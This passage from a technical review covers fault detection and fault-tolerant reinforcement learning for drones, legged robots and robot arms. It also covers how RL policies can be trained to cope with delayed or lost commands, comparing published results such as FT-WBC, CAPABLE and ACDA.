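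PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, compares each motor's current with the current expected for its command, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. If the current stays too low or too high for long enough, the software flags the motor as failed. The flag can indicate a lost propeller, a seized bearing or a blade rubbing against something. The thresholds need calibration for each type of drone.

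ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can infer lost thrust from the motion of the whole aircraft. According to ArduPilot's *VTOL Motor Thrust Loss Detection*, the software warns of a possible motor failure when an aircraft in vertical flight sinks for a second at or near full throttle while almost level. This method can detect thrust loss from many causes, but only after the aircraft has started to sink.

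The fault can also be in the sensor. In the user-forum thread *Missing ESC Telemetry Amp Data Causing Motor Failure Warning*, a PX4 drone warned of a motor failure on take-off although the rotor speeds appeared correct. Only one of the electronic speed controllers, the circuits that drive the motors, reported a valid current. The others reported values near zero, which the software could not distinguish from the readings for motors under no load.

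PX4's *Motor Failure Recovery* describes different rules for missing reports and abnormal currents. If a speed controller stops reporting, the software clears the failure when the reports return. It keeps a failure flag based on current until the motors are off after the flight, because the drone may respond to a failure by stopping the motor, and a stopped motor that draws no current looks healthy. A false alarm therefore also lasts for the rest of the flight.

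### Detectors that learn from data

A walking robot's feet strike the ground several times a second, which makes it hard to write a formula for each joint's normal response. A neural network can instead learn the normal response, or the signs of a fault, from data. Some policies infer faults from their own recent observations without a separate detector, as in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026). A separate detector has the advantage that engineers can measure how often it is wrong.

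Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, trained a small network on recordings of the four-legged robot Minitaur hopping with all its legs intact. The network compresses a leg's position, speed and two motor currents into two numbers, then reconstructs the four measurements from them. Because it was trained only on healthy movement, it reconstructs a damaged leg's measurements poorly. The reconstruction error serves as the residual.

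The detector's threshold favours catching damage over avoiding false alarms. For damage to the left and right front legs, the detector flagged 99.9% and 96.9% of the samples from the damaged robot, but also 15.6% and 17.5% of the samples from the healthy robot. At 60 samples a second, that is about ten false alarms a second, so a controller could not act on single samples. The damaged robot was hopping with a special three-legged gait, so the network may have partly detected the gait rather than the damage. The detector worked on recordings and did not control the robot.

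#### A fault probability for every joint

*FT-WBC* uses a network called the fault estimator to detect faults in a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with an arm on its back. The network receives the last five observations, which cover a tenth of a second. They include joint angles, joint speeds and previous commands, so the network can learn to compare commands with responses. It outputs a fault probability for each of the 12 leg joints and passes these probabilities directly to the policy.

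The estimator learns in simulation, where the true fault label for each joint is known. Its early outputs are close to random and would disrupt the training of the walking policy, so the policy receives the true labels for the first 3,000 of 80,000 training iterations and the estimator's fault probabilities after that. These probabilities also go to a module that limits how far the body leans towards a damaged leg when the arm reaches for something.

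In a test where a different joint failed each second, the estimator identified the failed joint within about 50 ms, or two to three control steps. This is about as fast as the simple threshold in the motor example, even though the estimator also has to identify which of 12 joints failed. The paper reports neither the percentage of correct detections nor a false-alarm rate. The missing false-alarm rate matters because 95% of the training episodes contained a fault, whereas a robot in use is healthy almost all the time.

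In simulation, the team measured how often the robot completed a walking and reaching task without falling. The figures are averages over six joints, with one faulty joint at a time:

| Controller | Joint with 10% torque | Joint with no torque | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg policy receives fault probabilities | 91.8% | 80.8% | 91.1% |
| Leg policy receives no fault information | 67.7% | 52.5% | 76.1% |
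| Robo-Duet, an earlier controller without fault handling | 37.5% | 29.4% | 56.2% |

Fault information therefore prevented more than half of the falls in each condition. The system also coped with locked joints, which did not occur in training. Knees were the hardest case, and the full system survived only 67 to 69% of attempts when a knee had no torque.

The team then ran 180 trials on the physical robot, which had to pick an object up from the ground and place it on a table. With a weakened joint, the robot stayed upright in 59 of 60 trials and placed the object in 53. With a joint that produced no torque, it stayed upright in 55 of 60 and placed the object in 47. With a locked joint, it stayed upright in 50 of 60 and placed the object in 39. Most falls happened with the highest table, at 90 cm, which forces the robot to tilt its body steeply. All the physical trials used the fault estimator,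 so the evidence that detection itself helps comes from simulation.

#### A separate controller for each fault

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagnosis to choose between controllers. A classifier, also trained on simulated labels, uses a window of recent observations to select one of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, or two failed hind legs. Each condition has its own expert, a part of the network that specialises in it, and only the selected expert controls the robot. The team left out the other single-leg failures because they are mirror images of the tested ones.

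They used 8,192 simulated robots to compare this design with a single network for all conditions. The two scored about equally without faults. The experts scored higher with a failed leg, and their lead was largest with two failed hind legs, when the robot has to drag its body along. Experts with 32 units per layer scored about as well as a single network with 128. These scores are training rewards, which combine speed, posture, smoothness and other terms, so they don't measure how often the robot fell.

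Turrisi and colleagues switched off both hind legs of a physical Go2 and steered it across flat ground on its front legs. They also drove it over rocks on three legs. These tests show that the system can run on real hardware, but the team reports no success rate for them and no accuracy or detection time for the classifier.

### When the detector is wrong

Neither paper tests its policy with a deliberately wrong diagnosis, so the consequences must be inferred from the designs. If the detector misses a fault, the policy keeps putting weight on a leg that cannot carry it. The row without fault information in the survival table roughly indicates how much this would reduce survival, but it may be too optimistic because that policy never received fault information. A policy that has learned to rely on a detector may do worse when the detector wrongly reports a healthy leg.

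A false alarm makes a healthy robot limp. In *FT-WBC*, it would also restrict how far the arm can reach. The effect could be more abrupt with separate experts, because a wrong classification could make a walking robot drop its hindquarters and drag itself. Identifying the wrong leg as failed may be worse than either error, because the robot then shifts weight off a good leg, possibly onto the failed one.

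The form of the output affects how much damage an error does. With a fault probability of 0.5, the policy can use a joint cautiously instead of abandoning it. A classifier that selects a single expert doesn't allow this, and if its output alternates between two conditions, the robot switches back and forth between two gaits. The classifier must also choose one of its four conditions even when the real cause is something else, such as a leg caught in a branch.

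Late responses are another cause outside those categories, and neither paper tests its detector on them. Training with simulated delays could teach a detector to recognise short delays, but the length of the history it receives limits how long a delay it can recognise. The fault estimator in *FT-WBC* receives a tenth of a second of history, while static friction held the miniature car still for about a second.

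## Can a policy adapt to a failed actuator without being told of it?

A policy can often keep a machine working after an actuator fails, even if no detector reports the fault. Engineers train it in a simulator that weakens or disables actuators at random, and the policy learns commands that still work. This avoids the thresholds and false alarms of a separate detector, but it provides no alarm when an actuator fails.

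### What recent commands and movements reveal

Suppose a floating robot is at rest 10 cm from its goal, and the policy fires the thruster that should push it there. If the thruster is dead, the robot is still at rest 10 cm away at the next step. A policy that receives only the present position and speed gets the same input again, so it repeats the command, and the robot can stay there indefinitely. If the input also includes the last few steps, it contains several commands to that thruster with no movement after them. The policy can learn to respond to this pattern by turning the robot and using another thruster.

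A detector also compares commands with responses, and both methods can miss the same faults. The history contains no evidence about a thruster that the policy hasn't used recently. A thruster that is stuck on adds a constant push, which may look like any other steady force. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that ordinary movement cannot reveal this fault and that the robot would need test commands to find it.

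A policy without memory can't identify the fault, but if many different faults occur in training, it may learn commands that work tolerably under most of them.

### A critic that receives the true fault

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward the actor will collect from the present state onwards, and training reinforces actions that do better than this estimate:

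advantage = reward collected − critic's estimate

Suppose a robot usually collects 100 points when healthy and 40 with four dead thrusters. In one attempt with dead thrusters, the actor finds a good manoeuvre and collects 50. A critic without information about the fault estimates something in between, say 70. The advantage is 50 − 70 = −20, so training discourages the manoeuvre. A critic with that information estimates 40, so the advantage is 50 − 40 = +10 and training encourages the manoeuvre. Over very many attempts the first critic's errors tend to cancel, but they add a lot of noise to the training signal.

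Giving the critic information that the actor lacks is called privileged critic training. Only the actor runs on the robot, so the robot needs no fault sensor. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested the method on a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. It had to reach a target up to 3 m away and stay within 5 cm of it for 50 steps. Thrusters could be weak, dead or stuck on. With four faulty thrusters, the policies succeeded this often:

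| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Actor receives the true fault at every step | 82.4% |
| Only the critic receives it, actor has memory | 70.2% |
| Only the critic receives it, actor has no memory | 66.4% |
| Trained without faults | 4.8% |
| Trained with faults, has memory, critic does not receive the fault | at most 4.0% |

Memory raised the success rate by only about four points, so the actor seems to have learned commands that tolerate faults more than it learned to identify faults. When the thrusters failed a quarter of the way through an attempt, success fell by 5.5 points with memory and 5.4 without. Receiving the true fault helped most when four thrusters were dead. The actor that received it succeeded in 80.1% of those attempts, compared with 52.2% for the actor with memory. With four weakened thrusters, the gap was under three points.

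The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Training with faults helped surprisingly little, and the results without the informed critic varied widely between training runs. The paper also describes the 4.8% policy inconsistently, in one place as trained without faults and in another as evidence that training with faults is insufficient. The informed critic clearly helped on this simulated robot, but other training methods may not do as badly elsewhere.

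### Joints that never failed in training

Training cannot cover every combination of joint, fault and severity. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a robot arm on a joint whose failure never occurred in training. They left a large vision-language-action model unchanged and trained a small network to correct its commands. Each correction is at most a tenth of the largest possible command, so the large model keeps most of the control.

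The system records the last 16 steps of commands and movements for each of the arm's seven joints. The same network processes every joint's record, so if it learns what a failure to move looks like in one joint, it can recognise it in another. The system also calculates how each joint would move the hand in the arm's current pose. Part of the training is predicting how far the joints and the hand will actually move, which requires no fault labels.

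In simulation, the team trained the network with locks on four joints and then locked a fifth. Average success over 28 tasks was:

| Method | Healthy arm | Newly locked joint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 91.4% | 24.8% |
| Conventional method that shifts motion to responsive joints | 81.6% | 32.9% |
| CAPABLE without history | 90.6% | 39.4% |
| Learned correction that processes all joints' histories together | 88.1% | 41.9% |
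| CAPABLE | 90.8% | 59.3% |

History added 20 points here, far more than memory added on the thruster robot. It also added 18 points on the joints that had failed in training, so the new joint alone does not explain the difference. The two studies use different robots, tasks and training methods, so they don't show how much memory helps in general.

CAPABLE also outperformed the large model alone when the new joint was only weakened or had a restricted range, but the method that processes all histories together did slightly better on these faults. Khoshnazar and colleagues point out that training included only locked joints, which barely move, while a weakened joint still partly responds.

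On a physical Franka arm, CAPABLE completed 24 of 30 trials and the method that processes histories jointly completed 13. Software held the chosen joint at a fixed angle, so no motor was broken. The large model wasn't tested alone on the arm, so these figures don't show how much adding a correction helped.

### Does an explicit estimate help?

A policy can also receive an estimate of each actuator's remaining strength. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives every joint a health value between 0 and 1, which is the effectiveness ε from the earlier fault formula. As in *FT-WBC*, a network trained on the true values in simulation passes its estimates to the policy. Here the network uses the last ten steps of observations and commands to estimate each joint's remaining strength rather than the likelihood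 of a fault.

On a simulated Go2 walking on flat ground with up to eight weakened joints, a policy trained without faults scored 12.4. Training with faults but without the estimate raised the score to 18.2, and adding the estimate raised it to 36.1. In a cube-stacking task for a robot arm, the corresponding success rates were 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4%. The paper's largest gain, 928% for a two-legged robot with six to eight weakened joints, starts from a score of only 3.9.

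These results come entirely from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave locked joints and delayed responses to future work. The network might respond to a delayed joint as if it were weak.

In the thruster study, giving the policy a readable fault estimate seemed to hurt its performance. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of the best policy with an informed critic. About six of those points come from other design differences, because the same network trailed by that much even without being trained to estimate the fault.

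The studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues' comparison policy lacked both the estimate and the ten-step history used to compute it, so part of their gain may have come from the history itself. In the thruster study, training with the informed critic had already enabled the actor to handle most faults, so an estimate had less room to improve it.

The information a policy uses to adapt does not have to be readable by people. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a network summarises recent flight data as numbers with no defined meaning and passes them to the policy. The simulated drone succeeded in 95% of attempts with weakened rotors, compared with 86% for existing adaptation methods.

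### Faults that nobody simulated

All these methods require faults during training. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that keeps a policy trained on a healthy robot unchanged and learns a correction to it while the robot runs. The method is named after the cerebellum, a part of the brain that makes fast corrections to movement.

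The system first records the joint movements of a healthy robot. During operation, it finds the matching point in the recorded stride and compares the robot's joint angles and speeds with the recording. If a knee lags behind, the system adjusts the correction for that part of the stride. The correction has a fixed upper limit, and its influence grows only when the robot's average reward falls well below its previous best, then fades when performance recovers.

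The team compared this method with others on two simulated bodies with weakened actuators: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and a humanoid.

| Policy | HalfCheetah score | Humanoid score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 3,612 | 8,168 |
| Trained with faults | 3,093 | 11,620 |
| Trained with faults, receives a fault estimate | 7,548 | 5,754 |
| Trained without faults, corrected while running | 7,239 | 13,981 |

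Only the run-time correction did well on both HalfCheetah and the humanoid, although the humanoid's scores varied by thousands of points between runs. An explicit fault estimate helped HalfCheetah greatly but hurt the humanoid. Under some of the most severe faults, the humanoid scored lower with the run-time correction than without it. Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute this to a loss of balance and coordination across the whole body, which corrections to individual joints cannot repair.

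All of these tests took place in simulation, where the reward is available at every step. A physical robot would have to measure its own performance to decide when to correct itself.

### What no policy can restore

Adaptation redistributes work among the actuators that still function, but it cannot produce a force or torque outside their combined range, which engineers call the machine's control authority. A quadrotor that loses one rotor is a clear example of this limit.

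Let F, B, L and R be the thrusts of the front, back, left and right rotors. The front and back rotors turn in one direction and the left and right rotors in the other. Each rotor also twists the drone's body against its own direction of rotation. With arm length ℓ and a constant c for the ratio of this twist to thrust, the rotors produce

total thrust = F + B + L + R

sideways tilting torque = ℓ · (L − R)

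forward tilting torque = ℓ · (B − F)

turning torque = c · (F + B − L − R)

To hover level without turning, the total thrust must equal the drone's weight W and the three torques must be zero. The only solution is a thrust of W/4 from every rotor.

If the front rotor fails, F is zero. B must also be zero or the drone will tip forward, so the left and right rotors each have to carry W/2. Both twist the body in the same direction, with a total torque of −cW, and the drone spins faster and faster until air resistance balances this torque. The back rotor could prevent the spin by producing W/2, but the drone would then tip over. No command prevents both the spin and the tipping, so even a well-trained policy cannot find one.

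Controllers therefore stop controlling the heading, the direction the drone points, to keep control of tilt and altitude. The back rotor can then correct tilt in only one direction. But the drone is spinning, so that direction turns through a full circle, and the remaining tilt errors cancel over each rotation, as *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) explains. The left and right rotors also need about twice their normal thrust, so a heavily loaded drone may not stay in the air.

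In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021), Sun, Cioffi and colleagues flew a physical quadrotor with a failed rotor, using only its own sensors and computer. It spun at more than 20 radians (three turns) per second, which blurred the camera images and caused large errors in the acceleration measurements. Their controller was told that a rotor had failed. In the simulations of *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a drone with a learned controller also had to keep turning after it lost a propeller, though much more slowly.

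The Franka arm tolerates a locked joint better because it has seven joints and needs only six to set the position and orientation of its hand. With one locked, the other six can often still reach the object, though not in every location.

### Adaptation without an alarm

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez argue that conventional detectors struggle with combined faults because each fault needs its own signature. With eight thrusters, three types of fault and up to four failures at once, there are 7,459 possible conditions, including the healthy one. A policy trained on random combinations doesn't need a list of them, and neither does a detector that estimates each actuator separately. However, such a detector can have trouble separating the effects of several thrusters on the same movement.

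An alarm can also trigger changes in parts of the system that the policy does not control. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, use one to change both the flight controller and the path planner. After a rotor failure, the planner lowers its acceleration limit to avoid manoeuvres that the damaged drone cannot fly. If a policy adapts without an alarm, the planner still plans for a healthy drone.

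This drone's detector has to be fast. In simulation, it detected a stopped motor in 0.028 s, and the drone recovered in 100% of flights. It took 0.184 s to detect a lost propeller, because the motor still turns, and the drone recovered in 90% of flights. With the same type of controller but a slower detector, which took 0.225 s and 0.253 s for the same two faults, the drone recovered in only 70% and 60% of flights. The team also flew damaged drones through a cluttered room and a forest, but warns that the detector may miss very slight or brief faults.

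Mathematical guarantees can depend on a detector too. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) prove that a quadrotor already moving along its planned path can, under certain conditions, stay on it with three rotors. They assume that a reliable detector identifies the failed rotor and that the controller switches instantly. They tested the controller only in simulation.

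The main danger of adapting without an alarm is hiding a gradual failure. If one joint of an arm slowly weakens and the policy compensates, the hand keeps moving almost normally while the other joints do more of the work. Operators may notice nothing until those joints reach their limits. Checking only the hand's path would miss the problem too, so the monitor must also compare each joint's commands with its movement.

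Such a monitor can run alongside an adaptive policy without sending it anything. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary inspection but doesn't make a healthy robot limp. Some adaptive systems already produce signals the monitor could use, such as the health values in Zhang and colleagues' system. In Jayasinghe and colleagues' system, a correction that stays large indicates a lasting mismatch between the policy and the robot, although a heavier load or a slippery floor can also keep the correction large.

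## How can a policy be trained to work with delay?

For a fixed delay, standard training methods work again if the policy's input includes the commands it has sent since the latest measurement. But long delays make this input hard to learn from, and when the delay varies, the list of commands no longer shows which ones have taken effect.

### The commands already on their way

Take the earlier robot arm that removes its whole error in a single step, and whose swings grew when its measurements were two steps old. Now suppose its input also includes its last two commands. Adding them to the measured distance gives the true distance:

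| Step | Measured distance (cm) | Last two commands | True distance | New command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0, 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0, −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm reaches the target and stays there, although the measurement reads 10 cm for two more steps.

For a fixed delay of d steps, the policy's input at step t becomes

x_t = ( s_(t−d), a_(t−d), …, a_(t−1) )

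This is the augmented state, made up of the last known state and the d commands from that moment on. One step later it is

x_(t+1) = ( s_(t−d+1), a_(t−d+1), …, a_t )

The new first entry, s_(t−d+1), depends only on chance and on s_(t−d) and a_(t−d), which are both in x_t. The other entries are the old list moved up one place, with the new command a_t at the end. So x_(t+1) depends only on x_t, a_t and chance, which gives x_t the Markov property that the delayed measurement alone did not have.

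The reward needs a similar adjustment, because it depends on the true present state, which x_t does not contain. The new problem therefore uses the average reward over all the states the machine could now be in:

R̃(x_t, a_t) = E[ R(s_t, a_t) | x_t ]

*Multitimescale Control and Communications With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) proves for a similar input that the best policy for this new problem is also best for the original delayed one. A simulator can supply the true reward without delay during training, and the policy no longer needs a reward once it is running on the machine.

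Wikman and colleagues credit this construction to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, who published *Markov Decision Processes with Delays and Asynchronous Cost Collection* in 2003. Operations researchers had been studying decisions based on outdated information since at least 1972.

### What a longer input costs

If a machine has a limited number of states and actions, the augmented state multiplies the number of states by

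(number of actions)^d

A small vehicle with three steering positions and three speeds has nine possible actions. With a delay of three steps, its policy has 9³ = 729 times as many states to learn about, and with a delay of five steps, 59,049 times as many.

Most robots take continuous commands, so each past command in the list adds numbers to the policy's input. The simulated one-legged robot Hopper has three motors, and 11 numbers describe its body. A delay of 24 steps adds 72 more, three for each step. A neural network doesn't have to be trained on every combination, but it needs more training to learn which numbers matter. According to Alves Neto, researchers try to reduce this extra training by compressing the history.

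Another remedy is to leave the long list out of the critic's input. An algorithm called belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL) trains its critic on true states, which the recorded data contain once the delay has passed. The thruster robot's training similarly gave the true fault only to the critic. Wikman and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot called Ant with a delay that was almost always five steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, scored 1,207 with the augmented state, while BPQL scored 4,179 with the same information.

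Even with the full list of commands, a policy loses more performance to delay on a less predictable machine. Wikman and colleagues trained BPQL on HalfCheetah, the flat two-legged runner, with different amounts of random noise in its motors. Without noise, the score fell from 8,159 at a delay of three steps to 5,778 at nine, then barely changed up to 21 steps before dropping at 24. With strong noise (a standard deviation of 20% of each motor's range), the score fell from 4,929 at three steps to 2,903 at nine and 1,776 at 21.

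### Memory, prediction and random delays

A recurrent policy, such as Neumark's LSTM, keeps its own summary of the past instead of a fixed list. At each step it computes

h_t = f( h_(t−1), o_t, a_(t−1) )

where h is the summary, o_t the latest observation and a_(t−1) the previous command. The designer doesn't have to decide how many past commands to include. This helps when nobody knows the longest delay or when some observations never arrive. In exchange, training has to process long sequences in order, which takes more memory and computing time, and it becomes harder to work out which of many past commands earned a reward. Alves Neto adds that results can depend heavily on technical details, such as where training cuts the recorded sequences.

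Another option is to predict the present state and give the prediction to an ordinary policy. For the arm, the prediction was a simple sum. For a walking robot, a neural network can learn from recorded movements how each command changes the state, then repeat that one-step prediction d times. The policy's input stays short however long the delay is.

Prediction suits machines whose motion is regular enough for a network to learn. An error in one predicted step carries over into the next, so predictions over many steps drift from the true state. A single predicted state can also mislead. If a pedestrian in front of a car is about to step either left or right, averaging the two outcomes places them in the middle, where they are least likely to be.

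Designers can also vary the delay at random in simulation, so that the policy doesn't rely on one value. This suits a machine whose delay nobody has measured, or a policy that has to run on many machines. The method is weak on its own, because a policy without memory or timestamps can't identify the current delay and learns a compromise instead. It can also train the policy on delays that don't match the real machine's.

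### A platoon with late radio messages

Liu and colleagues tested the augmented state and the choice of training delays on a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that keep their distance by exchanging data over radio. Each of the four following vehicles receives the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead and chooses its own acceleration every 50 ms. Other transmissions use the same radio channels, so messages sometimes wait in a queue.

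The number of commands sent since the latest measurement varies with the delay, but a standard neural network needs an input of constant length. The input therefore always contains enough past commands for the longest possible delay, along with the current delay in steps. The controller can determine this delay because the vehicle ahead transmits the length of its queue. If half a message is still waiting, the newest complete data are two steps old.

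The score in this study combines errors in distance and speed with penalties for strong or abrupt acceleration. With the full input, the followers' total score was 46% better than with the delayed measurements alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the command history. However, the simpler policy also lacked the delay value, so the comparison doesn't show how much the command history and the delay value each contributed.

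Another policy received the full input but trained with delays drawn evenly from one to five steps instead of delays from a simulated radio channel. Under the simulated radio delays, the original policy outperformed it by 52%. The original also needed only about 600 training attempts to reach a stable score, while the other policy needed about 8,000. On this task, training with the wrong delays hurt performance about as much as leaving out the history. The random delays occurred with unrealistic frequencies, and each was independent of the one before, whereas a full queue in the radio simulation delays several messages in a row.

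In one test drive, the original policy corrected its distance errors in about 3.5 seconds, while the policy trained with the wrong delays took about 5 seconds. No messages went missing in these simulations, so the results apply only to late data.

### When nobody knows the delay in advance

The age of the data is available to a follower in the platoon, but the delay of a command can't be known when the controller sends it. Many methods avoid this problem by making the delay constant. A buffer at the machine holds every command until the longest expected delay has passed since it was sent, so the policy can be trained with a fixed, known delay.

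This padding can waste a lot of time. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m from a stop line, and each control step lasts 100 ms. Commands usually take one step to arrive but occasionally take 24. With padding, every brake command takes 24 steps, or 2.4 s. The car covers 36 m in that time and crosses the line before it begins to brake. Wikman and colleagues simulated one delay pattern that is about as uneven, with delays of one or two steps 86% of the time and 22 to 24 steps the rest of the time.

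*Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Bouteiller et al., 2021) was an early attempt to train for varying delays without padding. Training usually reuses recorded experience, in which the commands come from an older version of the policy. Because a command can't affect any observation until its delay has passed, the paper's algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), can replace the recorded commands in that period with the ones the current policy would send, without invalidating the recorded observations. The policy learns from past delays but still can't control when its next command takes effect.

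#### A command for every arrival time

Wikman and colleagues' algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), sends a separate command for each possible arrival time. For the car, a message could contain the following braking commands, assuming the car keeps its speed until the message arrives:

| Message arrives after | Distance left | Braking needed to stop at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 28.5 m | 3.9 m/s² |
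| 2 steps | 27.0 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 3 steps | 25.5 m | 4.4 m/s² |

A small program at the machine, which Wikman and colleagues call the interaction layer, chooses the row when the message arrives. It timestamps every observation, and the policy's message returns the timestamp, so the layer can calculate the delay from its own clock. If the message takes three steps, the layer uses the third row. With that delay, the command in the first row would stop the car 3 m beyond the line.

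Each row also contains commands for the steps that follow, in case the next message is late or lost. If these run out, the layer repeats the last command. It discards any message that is older than the one in use, or that arrives later than the last row allows for.

To fill in the third row, ACDA has to predict what the machine will do during the three steps before the message arrives. The braking example assumed a constant speed, but in a real run earlier messages are still on their way, and their commands will change the machine's motion first. For the third row, ACDA assumes that those messages also take three steps, so it looks up the command that each of them contains for that delay. For the second row, it assumes two steps, and so on. These assumptions hold while the delay stays steady but fail when it suddenly changes. The layer later reports which message it used and how late it was,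 but the policy has to choose its commands before that report arrives.

ACDA then predicts where the machine will be. One neural network converts the last known state into a fixed number of values, and another updates these values once for each assumed command. The updated values represent the possible states and their probabilities, so the policy can take the uncertainty into account. A third network, needed only in training, turns the values back into probabilities, which the algorithm compares with the states that followed. The policy receives the updated values instead of a growing list of commands, so its input has the same length for every row.

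The messages are large. For Hopper's three motors, a message with 32 rows of 32 commands takes about 12 kilobytes. Sending one message per 8 ms control step requires roughly 12 megabits a second.

### How much does ACDA gain?

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five simulated walking and running robots, with 5% noise in the motors and five delay patterns, including their two Wi-Fi recordings. In the library recording, half the messages took a single 8 ms step and 99% took at most 16 steps. The scores with these delays were:

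| Algorithm | Ant | Humanoid | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA | 4,381 | 5,606 | 8,369 | 3,203 | 4,425 |
| BPQL, padded to 16 steps | 2,423 | 939 | 3,209 | 2,825 | 995 |
| VDPO, padded to 16 steps | 2,347 | 1,008 | 4,159 | 1,797 | 2,696 |
| VDPO, padded to 2 steps | 4,133 | 5,087 | 8,672 | 2,994 | 4,800 |
| Dreamer | 1,130 | 2,867 | 1,222 | 1,142 | 1,580 |
| SAC, latest observation only | 168 | 955 | 3,325 | 616 | 514 |
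| DCAC | 983 | 266 | 1,040 | 40 | 232 |

VDPO (variational delayed policy optimization) first trains an expert without delay, then trains the delayed policy to imitate it. This works in a simulator but not for training directly on the physical machine. Dreamer makes decisions using a learned model of its surroundings.

ACDA scores far higher than the algorithms padded to 16 steps, but much of this lead comes from the padding. With only two steps of padding, VDPO more than doubles its score on HalfCheetah and overtakes ACDA there and on Walker2d. The shorter padding means some messages arrive too late for their intended step, but this hurts performance less than delaying every command to 16 steps.

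In the full results, ACDA had the highest score in 23 of the 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern when compared with rivals padded for long delays. The results contain two exceptions, though the paper's text mentions one. When Wikman and colleagues also included versions of the rivals that assume shorter delays, ACDA led in 15 of the 25.

ACDA still has the advantage of not requiring anyone to find the right amount of padding, and a poor choice can greatly lower the score. With the library delays, BPQL scored 2,917 on Ant with two steps of padding and −150 with three. Each score is the best an algorithm reached during training, averaged over ten attempts, so small differences mean little. None of these tests used ACDA to control a physical machine, and even the recorded Wi-Fi delays were replayed in a simulator.

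### Merging when most messages never arrive

In *Novel Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robust Decision Making of CAV under Delays*, Kherroubi (2024) trained a simulated car to join a motorway using radio data about the vehicles around it. During training, 70% of the messages never arrived, and the rest were 50 ms late on average.

Missing messages distort learning. Reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards, and in this study the weight falls by 2% per step. If the next message comes after 400 ms instead of 100 ms, an ordinary algorithm still counts the gap as one step. Kherroubi's algorithm, the Blind Actor-Critic, divides the gap into equal steps and estimates the missing rewards. For example, if the steps are 100 ms long and the reward changes from −0.2 to −0.6 over a 400 ms gap, the algorithm fills in −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6. It then reduces the weight of everything after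 the gap by 8% instead of 2%.

This correction affects only training. The policy receives neither its past commands nor a predicted state, so its input still lacks the information that the augmented state adds.

Kherroubi tested four policies with average delays of 10 to 90 ms and losses of 10 to 90%, with 10,000 merges for each of the 25 combinations:

| Training | Collisions | Emergency braking |
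|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, no delay or loss | 15 | 23 |
| Ordinary algorithm, with delay and loss | 7 | 7 |
| Ordinary algorithm, with delay and loss, missing data estimated by a motion model | 15 | 27 |
| Blind Actor-Critic, with delay and loss | 0 | 0 |

Training with delay and data loss halved the number of collisions, even with the ordinary algorithm. Estimating the missing data with an approximate motion model removed that benefit, which suggests that predicting missing data poorly can be worse than not predicting it at all.

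Losses did more harm than delays. At the average speed of 114 km/h, a car travels less than 3 m in 90 ms, and the average safety distance was about 54 m. Several missing messages in a row leave a much longer gap between messages. The simulation dropped each message independently, so with 10% loss, the chance that five given messages are all lost is one in 100,000. Real outages tend to affect many messages at once, so the same low average loss rate can be more dangerous on a real network than in this test.

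The Blind Actor-Critic handled higher losses and longer delays than the averages it trained with. The evidence is a count of simulated merges, though Kherroubi calls the result a guarantee of robust driving. The totals in the table may not cover all 250,000 merges, and even if they do, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 80,000.

### Delays that training did not cover

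Training optimizes average performance, which rare delays barely affect. Suppose an unusually long delay makes a robot fall in one of every 10,000 attempts. Even if the robot scores zero on that attempt, the average drops by only 0.01%. This is much less than the normal variation between training runs, so the algorithm gets almost no signal to correct the problem.

ACDA's high average scores with the library delays can hide what happens during the longest ones. The algorithm had rows for delays of up to 16 steps, but the longest recorded delay was 49 steps, or 392 ms. When a message is that late, the layer discards it. If no other message gets through, the layer works through its remaining commands and then repeats the last one. A car at 15 m/s travels almost 6 m in 392 ms. ACDA's training doesn't limit how long the layer can repeat a command or check whether that command is still safe.

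The mathematical results don't close this gap. Liu and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible policy under the delays in the model, and training may produce a worse one. Wikman and colleagues say it is an open problem whether ACDA's training reliably converges and how close the result comes to the best possible policy. Even the best possible policy would only have the highest average score, so it could still cause a rare collision if the same behavior performed better the rest of the time. A limit on what the machine may do under an unexpected delay has to come from outside the policy, for example from a shield that checks each command before the machine carries it out.

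## What should a controller assume about commands it cannot confirm?

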